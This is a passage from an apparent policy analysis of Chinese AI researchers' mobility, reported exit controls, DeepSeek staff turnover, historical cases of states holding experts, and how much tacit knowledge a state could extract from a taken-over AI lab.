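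The study also appears to confuse researchers with other people who share their names. The American institutions it links to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and the average author supposedly has 61 publications. It lists Liang Wenfeng, the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, and Ge Ruiqi, Wang Peiyi and Wang Bingxuan as having gone to the United States and stayed. But Ge and Wang Peiyi were still on DeepSeek's team in September 2026, according to the company's author list, and Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent in late 2025, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, an English summary of a Chinese article.

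OpenAlex has probably confused some DeepSeek engineers with other people of the same name. These errors add foreign institutions to careers that had none, so the true share of authors with purely Chinese careers could well be above 55%, unless unrecorded study abroad is very common. The figure of 15 people still in the United States is too unreliable to use.

Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update, published through the Hoover Institution, covers two more papers and 356 authors, 271 of them with known affiliations. The share who had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions barely changed, at 53.5%. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to have stayed there.

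The 70.3% figure covers only people who worked on a DeepSeek paper, so it mostly leaves out researchers who went to the United States and never came back. It is therefore not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general. The update concludes that American institutions "train researchers who leave," but the way the sample was chosen almost guarantees that result for this group.

#### Who has left DeepSeek

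DeepSeek's author lists are more useful for measuring departures because the company puts an asterisk beside contributors who have since left. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model it released in April, marks ten of about 270 names in research and engineering. The report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), marks nine of about 465.

Seven of the nine people marked with an asterisk in September had been on the earlier list without one, which suggests that 6% or 7% of the team leaves each year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because anyone who left before contributing to the later model would be missing from the later list. Several names on the earlier list are missing from the later one, though some of those people may have changed how they sign.

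The core of the team has been about as stable. Zegart and Johnston listed 31 people who had signed all five early papers, the last of which came out in January 2025. In September 2026, 27 of the 31 were still on DeepSeek's list without an asterisk. That is low turnover for a lab that became world-famous in the meantime and whose staff competitors would like to hire.

The lists don't show why people stayed, however.

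### Chinese researchers in the United States

The best-known older source is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its researchers took a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and looked up the 675 authors. They used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to where the author came from. Among those with a first degree from China, 56% were studying or working at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones.

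MacroPolo repeated the study with authors from NeurIPS 2022. Over those three years, the share of authors from China rose from 29% to nearly half. Chinese institutions' share rose from 11% to 28%, while US institutions' share fell from 59% to 42%. American organisations still depended heavily on Chinese graduates, who made up 38% of their top AI researchers in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

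More Chinese researchers were therefore choosing to stay in China several years before the press reported any travel restrictions on AI staff. The size of the shift is less certain. The Economist points out that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field, because Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best researchers in America work at secretive labs that publish little.

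*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were at a US institution that year. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Sheehan told KrASIA that the result was "honestly quite surprising", given the worsening relations between the two countries.

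The study looked people up through LinkedIn and personal websites, which should avoid most of the confusion over names. But it classified institutions by headquarters location, so someone who moved to an American company's lab in Beijing would presumably count as having stayed in the United States. The sample of 100 is also small, and everyone in it was already publishing at a top conference in 2019, so it excludes anyone who started a career in the past few years.

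The result fits an earlier CSET finding that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later.

Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who returned to China and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and is one of the country's best labs.

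The Carnegie and Hoover figures are compatible because they describe different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States and found that most stayed. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on a Chinese lab's papers and found that most were in China. Judging exit controls would require starting with a group of researchers working in China and counting how many leave, which none of these studies does.

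### Moves between Chinese companies

Chinese business reporters closely track moves within the country. Tech Planet's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counted more than 100 moves by senior AI staff at the large technology companies and the best-known model startups over the previous year. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, ByteDance's foundation model team. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that about 30 of them joined Tencent, although Tech Planet identifies the destination only as a large domestic company.

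The table gives some of the better-documented moves.

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Chang, who led multimodal pre-training | Alibaba | ByteDance | Second half of 2024 |
| Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model | DeepSeek | Tencent | Late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong, who worked on multimodal models | DeepSeek | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving startup | January 2026 |
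| Feng Jiashi, who led visual research at Seed | ByteDance | Tencent | In the year to November 2026 |
| Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to the GLM-4.5 model | Zhipu | Moonshot AI | 2026 |
| Lin Junyang, technical head of the Qwen models | Alibaba | His own startup in Shanghai | 2026 |
| Wu Tian, a group vice-president | Baidu | Sany, a machinery maker | After October 2026 |

DeepSeek has lost people in the same way. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* reports that at least five key researchers have left since the second half of 2025, for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai. But a recruiter told Tech Planet that DeepSeek and Moonshot are more stable than the big companies, and that until very recently hardly any core members of DeepSeek had left to found startups.

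A headhunter quoted in *AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026) describes three waves of movement in three and a half years, starting when competitors hired people away from Baidu's language model team. Tech Planet adds that many researchers now treat a job at a big company as a step toward something else. Promotion there has become harder as the companies merge teams, and investors are keen to back people with a prestigious name on their CV.

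Tech Planet describes people leaving the big companies for competitors, startups or traditional industries such as carmaking. It doesn't list emigration. This is only weak evidence that few people emigrate, because Tech Planet's information comes largely from recruiters who fill jobs in China, and a Chinese publication has good reason to avoid the subject.

A headhunter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* estimates that about 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training run. If that is roughly right, ten departures from this group would hurt more than hundreds from the rest of the industry, and a ministry would need only a short list of names to cover the whole group.

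### What a perfect exit ban would save

An example with invented numbers shows how much an exit ban could affect one lab. Suppose the lab has 130 people, and each year 3% move abroad and 10% go to Chinese rivals. Nobody stops working, and new hires aren't counted. The lab keeps 87% of its people each year, so about 86 (130 × 0.87³) remain after three years.

A perfect exit ban would stop everyone who wanted to move abroad. If they all stayed at the lab, the lab would keep 90% of its staff each year and end up with about 95 people.

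| Invented scenario | Lost each year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| No exit ban | 13% | 86 |
| Perfect exit ban | 10% | 95 |
| Perfect exit ban, but half of those it stops join a Chinese rival | 11.5% | 90 |
| No exit ban, but only half as many people leave for rivals | 8% | 101 |

The ban keeps nine people at the lab, or four if half of those who can't go abroad join a domestic competitor instead. Halving the losses to domestic competitors, without a ban, would keep 15. A lab that wanted to keep its team together would do better to focus on pay and interesting work than on restricting travel.

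The result depends on most people who leave the lab staying in China. If the lab instead lost 10% a year abroad and 3% to rivals, the perfect ban would leave it with about 119 people. Nothing published suggests that any Chinese lab is in that position, but nobody outside the labs has the figures to rule it out.

The example also treats all 130 people as equally valuable, but those with offers from abroad are probably better than average. A ministry that wants to keep them away from American labs would still be concerned even if they were only a quarter of the departures. It wouldn't count the 34 people who went to Chinese rivals in the first scenario as a loss. Its whole problem would be the ten who went abroad, which a perfect ban would solve.

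### Whether exit controls backfire

Critics argue that exit controls drive away the people they are meant to keep. A student who expects to need permission to travel once she is successful has a reason to leave before then. A founder has a reason to set up the company abroad from the start. A Chinese researcher at Google who is thinking of going home has to consider that he may not be able to leave again.

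Even a modest effect could cancel the benefit. If 12 people left the invented lab as soon as they heard that a ban was coming, the lab would have 86 people after three years, the same as without a ban.

Each part of the argument can be compared with what has happened since 2025, though the evidence is thin.

If young people were hurrying to leave China, more of them should be going abroad to study. Chinese enrolment in US higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026). That was six years before the first reports of restrictions on AI staff. The pandemic and American visa policy could explain the lower numbers since then, but they could also hide a rush to leave, because students who want to leave but can't get a visa don't appear in American enrolment figures.

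Hiring at DeepSeek is a more direct test of whether the passport custody reported in March 2025 deterred ambitious engineers from joining. The lab's list of research and engineering contributors grew by roughly 70% between the two 2026 reports. Some of that growth may come from listing people more generously, and DeepSeek's fame must have attracted many applicants regardless of its travel rules. Still, any deterrent effect was evidently too weak to stop the lab from growing.

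**Companies founded abroad.** Manus's move to Singapore is the obvious example, but American investment rules also gave its founders a reason to leave. Several well-known people who left big companies more recently have founded startups in China. Lin Junyang chose Shanghai, although he had led one of the world's most widely used families of open models and could surely have raised money elsewhere. No one seems to have counted how many Chinese AI startups have moved abroad since 2025, so the evidence is limited to a few prominent cases on each side.

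The fact that 87 out of 100 researchers stayed in the United States is weak support for the argument, because about 90% of Chinese doctoral graduates were already staying long before anyone reported controls on AI staff. Sheehan and Zhuang also collected their data in 2025, before Bloomberg reported that agencies required prior approval for travel.

Some very senior people have returned since the first warnings about travel. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to run ByteDance's AI research, after ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading him, according to 智能涌现. Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, now leads Tencent's foundation models. Both made their decisions before the May 2026 reports, so they may have thought the restrictions applied to other people.

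The reported approval requirement has been public for only about six months, and Order No. 841 has been in force for less than three. In workforce data, a researcher in California who decided this autumn not to return to China would look the same as one who had never considered returning. If the rules discourage people from returning, the effect will probably show up in 2027 or 2028, when fewer people than expected join Chinese labs.

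#### Pay, status and visas

The main reply to the backfire argument is that exit controls matter little to most researchers compared with money, interesting work and how the United States treats them.

Pay has risen very fast. Around the end of 2025, according to Tech Planet, one big company began offering core staff at leading model companies about three times their salaries, and a startup responded by raising its core staff's pay to at least 10 million yuan a year. The recruiter says that hiring a key member of DeepSeek would now take at least 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million. At least for the few people who can get such offers, staying in China now means giving up much less money.

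Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, China offered few opportunities to work on the most advanced AI. Chinese researchers can now do that work at several companies there, in their own language and near their families.

American policy has pushed in the same direction since 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa renewal delays, searches of researchers' phones and laptops at the border, and prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) also cites the Trump administration's crackdown on immigration and growing hostility to China in Silicon Valley.

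This reply is convincing about the period up to 2025, when pay and visas were changing and the exit controls were mostly not yet in place. It is less convincing about the future, because researchers with young children or elderly parents abroad may care a lot about whether they can travel, and a higher salary would not make up for being unable to visit a dying parent. The controls are also harder to ignore if, as reported, they now extend to spouses and children.

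Employers also don't seem to think travel restrictions are enough to keep their staff. Although DeepSeek wasn't short of cash, it began looking for outside investors in 2026. According to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026), it wanted the money to persuade its researchers to stay, because rival labs with higher valuations were trying to hire them.

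## Does holding people deliver what they know?

Governments have often stopped experts from leaving, but they have found it harder to get good work out of the people they held. They did best when they could test the results and the experts had something to gain. An AI lab would be a difficult case, because outsiders can't easily judge much of what its best engineers do.

### Qian Xuesen in the United States

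Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in older American documents) was a Chinese engineer who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on secret rocket projects for the US military. In June 1950 the US Army revoked his security clearance because the FBI suspected he had joined a communist group in the 1930s. Two weeks later he decided to return to China. The US government ruled that it could deport him but kept him in the country for five years, presumably because officials thought he knew too much, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The forgotten 'spy' case of a rocket scientist*.

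During that time he needed permission to leave Los Angeles County, and FBI agents followed him and his family. The government revoked the order against him on 3 August 1955, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (1955), and he sailed in September. A year later he was running the institute in charge of China's missile development.

Holding Qian delayed the transfer of his knowledge to China by five years. He saw no secret American work after June 1950, so any secrets he took home were old. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* (Aftergood, 2008) disputes a 1998 US intelligence briefing's allegation that he took Titan missile technology with him, noting that the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, after he had left. China probably needed his secrets less than his ability to plan a research programme and train engineers, which had not gone out of date.

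The United States got no more military work from Qian. He taught at the California Institute of Technology and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*, a 1954 textbook that engineers in other countries could also read. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he had decided in 1949 to become an American citizen, though his wife later denied that he ever applied. If the newspaper is right, he wanted to stay until the investigation changed his mind. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep him, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

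Qian's order was one of about 150 that the Immigration Service issued against Chinese people with useful technical skills, according to the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy's *Chinese Students in the United States, 1948-55* (1956). The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, puts the number at roughly 175. The State Department's *Telegram 752 to Geneva* (1955) reports 129 orders outstanding in March 1955. By the end of that year all these people were free to leave, but only 39 had done so.

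The committee thought that many of them had never minded the orders, and that some had tried to leave only to satisfy the Chinese government. It was defending American policy, so its account of their motives should be read with some caution. But jobs may well have kept more people in the country than the orders did. In a 1953 survey of students who had received American aid, 161 of the 172 technical graduates with jobs were working in the field they had trained for.

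### Soviet scientists who asked to leave

From the early 1970s the Soviet Union refused to let many Jewish scientists emigrate, often on the grounds that they had once had access to secrets. Applying could also end a career. Alexander Lerner, a prominent specialist in control theory, lost his post after he applied in 1971 and couldn't leave until 1988. The physicist Mark Azbel waited from 1972 to 1977. He helped run a seminar in a private Moscow flat where scientists who had lost their jobs could keep up with research.

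As with Qian, the state kept these scientists' skills from other countries but wasted them at home. It may have thought this worthwhile if the punishment discouraged others from applying. China's reported controls on AI staff differ because researchers who need approval for a trip can keep working on their lab's main model. But if officials treated a travel request as a sign of disloyalty and moved the researcher to less sensitive work, they would lose that person's help at once. They would also gain less from the delay than in the earlier cases, because AI training methods go out of date quickly.

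### Prison design bureaus

Joseph Stalin's secret police got much more out of the engineers they held. They arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, in October 1937 and made him sign a false confession. In late 1938 Stalin authorised a prison near Moscow where captive designers would develop bombers. *The Tupolev Company*, an essay by the historian Asif Siddiqi for the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, describes guards following the engineers around the workshops. The prisoners could not sign their drawings, so they stamped them with numbers.

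The prison had four design teams, and two of their projects led to important warplanes, the Pe-2 and the Tu-2. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s. *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (Kinville, 2016) credits the Pe-2 to a team under Vladimir Petlyakov, while a HistoryNet review of a memoir by Leonid Kerber, one of the prisoners, credits it to Tupolev's group. In both accounts the designers were prisoners, so people can sometimes be forced to do creative technical work.

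Several things made it possible. The police had imprisoned whole teams, so colleagues who knew each other's methods could go on working together. An aircraft is also fairly easy to test. Testers could measure the Tu-2's top speed (528 km/h) and bomb load (three tonnes), so a team that designed a bad plane on purpose would have risked exposure at the first trials. The prisoners had a great deal to lose, since the police had shot many of their colleagues. They were relatively well fed and could hope for release, but never knew when or whether it would come. The police freed Tupolev in July 1941 for his work on the Tu-2.

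Even so, the police depended on the prisoners' honesty. They first ordered Tupolev's team to design a four-engine dive bomber that could fly at 10,000 metres. The team unanimously judged this virtually impossible and argued for two engines. According to HistoryNet, the people watching the team knew nothing about aviation. They could hardly have told whether the engineers were right or were avoiding a hard job. A more frightened team might have spent years on a hopeless design because nobody dared to object.

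It is also doubtful that the engineers produced more in prison than they would have in freedom. Tupolev had designed several major bombers before his arrest and spent about a year in an ordinary prison, and the Tu-2 reached the front in large numbers only in June 1944. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016), an introduction to recent research on the Soviet camps, describes officials' illusion that forced labour cost almost nothing. The police even arrested geologists because the camps needed them for mining. The prison bureaus' successes are well known, but there is no record of what the same engineers, and those who died, would have built had they been free.

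The Soviet state later confined weapons scientists under milder conditions in closed cities, secret research towns that did not appear on maps. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) argues that these cities borrowed features from the camps. Their residents generally had better housing and food than other Soviet citizens. A closed city is a closer model for a nationalised AI lab than Tupolev's prison, because the state combined restrictions on movement with privileges and interesting work.

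#### Drawings, captured engineers and a copied bomber

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union also tried to obtain know-how from foreigners. It had a group of German rocket engineers under Helmut Gröttrup write detailed reports on the V-2 missile and prepare a full set of drawings, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. These documents were evidently not enough, and in October 1946 the Soviet authorities put leading engineers and their families on sealed trains to Russia without warning.

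War on the Rocks reports that, even with the Germans' help, the Soviets did not launch a V-2 on their own soil until a year later, in October 1947, using German-made parts. They had drawings, parts and the people who understood them, but the launch still took longer than Moscow had hoped. At least one early rocket strayed as far as 180 kilometres from its intended path. The Soviet programme continued to rely on the Germans, particularly the guidance specialists.

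Copying a finished product can work better if the copying team is already very good. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East, and Stalin ordered Tupolev, who was by then free, to build a replica. Tupolev would have preferred to build his own design, but his engineers adapted the plane to Soviet engines and metric materials, and the copy flew in May 1947. They could copy it because they already knew how to design bombers. In Siddiqi's account, the project also helped the Soviet aviation industry to modernise. The B-29 copy is probably the closest historical parallel to a government obtaining a model's weights without its creators.

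### Field studies of tacit knowledge

Sociologists have studied what written instructions leave out. In the early 1970s Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a type of gas laser first built at a Canadian defence laboratory. His 1974 article, *The TEA Set*, reports that no group succeeded using written sources alone. Every group that got a laser working had personal contact with people who already had one. Advice from an intermediary who had never built the laser did not help.

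Collins later watched a physicist build another TEA laser and saw why the published papers were not enough. A wiring diagram showed which parts to connect, but not that one of the leads had to be very short. Some people who had built working lasers had kept the lead short without realising it mattered.

Others held back on purpose, answering visitors' questions but volunteering little. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. These scientists worked at friendly laboratories that were only mild rivals, and nobody was forcing them to help. An engineer who resented her employer could do the same, and it would be very hard to prove.

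Collins's 2001 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* describes how physicists measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. A Moscow group made the measurement about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated it. A Glasgow group succeeded after exchanging visits with the Russians. One trick was to run the thread that held the crystal across the bridge of the nose to grease the thread. Collins distinguishes between knowledge that experts conceal, knowledge they don't mention because they don't realise the other person lacks it, and knowledge they don't know they are using. Threats could deter only concealment, because experts don't withhold the other two kinds deliberately.

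Governments very tightly control both the people and the documents involved in nuclear weapons design. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and compared the histories of several countries' bomb programmes. The designers used computer simulations, but needed judgement to decide when to trust the results. They had developed this judgement through nuclear tests and by working with older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted new weapons would have to reinvent part of the skill.

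Their historical comparison supports this, though not conclusively. The Soviet Union had detailed information on the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it in the United States. Each still took roughly six years to test a bomb, about twice as long as the Americans. But both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, which accounts for much of the delay. The designers may also have overstated how hard they were to replace, since they had budgets and a testing programme to defend.

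A larger quantitative study suggests that losing one outstanding person does limited damage. *Superstar Extinction*, a 2010 article by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examines 112 leading life scientists who died while still active. It compares their co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators lived. Because the deaths were unexpected, they are unlikely to reflect a decline that had already begun. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. It fell most for those whose research topics were closest to the dead scientist's.

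That is a substantial loss, but most of the co-authors' work evidently continued, probably because they had already learned much from the person who died. If one of an AI lab's best engineers stopped cooperating, her colleagues could likewise keep using much of what she had taught them. The study doesn't cover what happens when a whole team leaves or works unwillingly, which is the greater danger in a takeover. Biologists also usually run separate laboratories, whereas dozens of engineers may depend on one person's decision during a large training run.

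### What a state could order from an AI lab

A state that took over a lab could demand its files and require its engineers to show up. The table separates these demands from work whose quality depends more on how willing the engineer is to do it.

| What the state wants | Can it order this? | How could it check? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Run the model on the same tests as the lab's public service |
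| Training code | Yes | Repeat a small training run and compare the results |
| Logs of past runs, including failures | Yes, if the lab kept them | Compare them with the cluster's own record of jobs |
| Handover documents | Yes, but the author decides what to include | Ask an outside engineer to follow them without help |
| Judgement about data | Only a decision, not the best one | Train models on several choices, at considerable cost |
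| Diagnosis of a failed run | Only attendance and effort that others can see | See whether the run recovers, though not how soon it could have |
| Running a large cluster | Shifts and procedures | Monitor lost computing time, which may have many causes |

Judgement about data is the hardest to inspect. An engineer deciding how much code, mathematics and ordinary text to use in training relies on small experiments, but a mixture that works on a small model may do badly on a large one. The weapons designers had a similar problem deciding when to trust a simulation. A supervisor can read every experiment the engineer ran and still not know that she expected the chosen mixture to do badly on the large model.

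Running a cluster is easier to monitor. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. If a new team took over such a cluster and the rate of useful work dropped sharply, officials would see the drop within days, though they might not know whether inexperience, faulty chips or deliberate slowness had caused it.

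#### How an expert could hold back

An unwilling expert would not need to sabotage anything. She could investigate reasonable explanations in an unhelpful order.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run goes wrong and there are three possible causes, each of which takes four days to test. The engineer privately thinks there is an 80% chance that the data is at fault, and a 10% chance each for the hardware and the settings. She will find the cause in 5.2 days on average if she tests the data first, and in 10.8 days if she tests it last. Testing it last delays the run by more than five days on average, even though every test is sensible and every entry in the log is true.

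With ten such problems in a year, the lab would lose about eight weeks. A manager might notice the slowdown, but new management, departures or a harder project could also explain it. Tupolev's guards could at least judge his work by the test flight. Officials can also test an AI lab's model, and a very poor one would arouse suspicion, but nobody knows exactly how good it would have been if everyone had done their best.

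A government could make this kind of underperformance harder by asking two engineers to diagnose the problem separately, bringing in specialists from another Chinese lab, or rewarding the team for results. China has enough strong labs to supply outside reviewers, whom Stalin's police mostly lacked. But reviewers who didn't know the system would need time to learn it from the people they were checking, and engineers who had worked together for years might protect one another.

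### Getting willing work

Most engineers at a Chinese lab are willing to work, and a government that took over the lab might get their full effort without threatening anyone. Qian's career illustrates how much willingness matters. He could contribute nothing to the American missile programme while he was under suspicion, but he worked on missiles for decades in China, where he had resources, authority and national recognition.

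Pay would help, but it might not be enough for people who already receive offers worth millions of yuan a year. Patriotism could persuade some to stay, especially if officials presented the project as a contest with the United States or a response to danger. Others would stay for their colleagues. DeepSeek's core team has changed little, so a state that kept the same people working together under the same leader might find that they stayed mainly out of loyalty to the team. Replacing the leader with an official could destroy that loyalty.

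Secrecy could also discourage researchers. Those who joined a lab that publishes papers under their names and gives away its models may value the recognition and knowing that others can use their work. If a takeover ended publication, some would lose much of their reason for being there, even on the same salary.

No study appears to have measured how an exit ban affects the work of AI researchers who are otherwise content. The history suggests that restrictions do the most harm when they come with suspicion and exclusion, as they did for Qian and the Soviet scientists, and less when people keep their status and work.

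### Whether publication and AI could replace people

There is a good argument that tacit knowledge matters less in AI than in lasers or bombs. AI researchers work mostly with code and data, which are easy to record and copy, and they publish a great deal. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 even has a section on two methods that failed, the kind of information laboratories often leave out of papers. A team elsewhere could read it and avoid those methods without meeting a DeepSeek engineer.

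Engineers' skills can also be built into software. When Meta trained its OPT-175B language model in 2021 and 2022, on about 1,000 chips, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The much larger Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, because automated tools handled the other interruptions. The two counts aren't quite comparable, but the difference is large. A state that took over the Llama 3 cluster would also get the software, and with it much of what the earlier engineers had learned.

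But publication doesn't give other groups everything they need. DeepSeek released R1's weights without its training data or full training code, so other groups had to reconstruct those parts. In the laser study, British laboratories had the published papers and still needed contact with people who had a working laser. An AI engineer can try thousands of variations more easily than a physicist can rebuild a laser, which makes up for some missing instructions unless each attempt occupies a large cluster for weeks.

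Open weights are also no longer guaranteed for the best Chinese models. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, describes three levels:

- A model that performs below the strongest existing open model can go through the normal release process.
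- A model that matches or beats the strongest open model, but not the frontier, needs further analysis before DeepSeek decides.
- DeepSeek will not release the weights of a model that reaches the frontier in a risk area unless the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin.

The risk areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights. But the document had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December, according to Guancha, which relied on copies others had saved, so it is unclear whether the policy is final.

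If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights, the Chinese government could still obtain them from the company, but a foreign lab could not download them. An engineer who had helped train the model would then be more valuable to that lab, and officials would have a stronger reason to stop the engineer from leaving. An exit ban can protect less as DeepSeek publishes more, because foreign labs can learn from the papers and the model itself.

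AI systems that do research could further reduce the state's dependence on people. An AI agent that runs experiments can record each idea, test and result, and the state can copy both the agent and its records. In the invented example, several agents could test the data, hardware and settings at the same time, so it would no longer matter which the engineer chose to check first. They could also give officials a second opinion on her diagnosis. People in the industry take this possibility seriously. Guancha reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US lab Anthropic, has called for a speed limit on AI's role in developing its successors.

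People would still have to choose the agents' goals, decide how much computing power to give each idea, and notice when a result is too good to be true. Some tacit knowledge may move from running experiments to supervising the systems that run them. But fewer people might need it. If ten engineers could direct work that used to take a hundred, an exit ban could cover the whole group more easily, and each of the ten could do more damage by holding back.

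### Sending people to a joint project

If a joint international AI project put its laboratory outside China, China would have to lift its travel controls on the people it had tried hardest to keep. They might also need an export licence to explain restricted technology to foreign colleagues.

Short, supervised visits would be the easiest to approve, but they are poorly suited to this kind of work. Collins found that people learning to build a laser often needed prolonged contact with someone who had built one. A DeepSeek engineer on a five-day trip could give a lecture and answer questions. She would probably need to be there when a training run failed in order to help a foreign team rescue it, and that might be three months after she arrived.

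Long stays abroad make an engineer's return harder to guarantee, unless her family has to remain in China. She may refuse an assignment on those terms, or spend it looking forward to the end. A foreign partner might also object to relying on her family's confinement, even if it wanted her help.

If the foreign researchers came to China, Chinese staff would not have to leave, and the computers could stay there too. But the foreigners would have to trust that they could go home, and an American engineer who had read about bankers unable to leave Shanghai might want more than an official's promise. Their governments would also worry about what they might reveal. A sealed campus would reassure both countries' security services, but the people living there would find it uncomfortably similar to a closed city.

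Each government could also tell its staff to withhold their best methods. The other side would find this as hard to detect as a supervisor would if an unwilling employee did the same. The risk is probably greatest if the Chinese team only teaches. If both teams train one model that both countries can use, an engineer who hides a solution also delays a model for her own country. Engineers working on the same training run would also pick up habits from each other that nobody had thought to write down.

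China and the United States have dealt with a similar dispute over freedom to leave before. In September 1955, after China accused the United States of holding Chinese students, the two governments agreed that any Chinese person who felt blocked from returning home could ask India's embassy in Washington for help. By mid-December, the embassy had reported no cases of anyone being stopped, according to the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy. A joint AI project could give its researchers a similar right to appeal to a neutral country. China would have to promise not to use exit bans against foreign staff and to let its own engineers leave again after a visit home.
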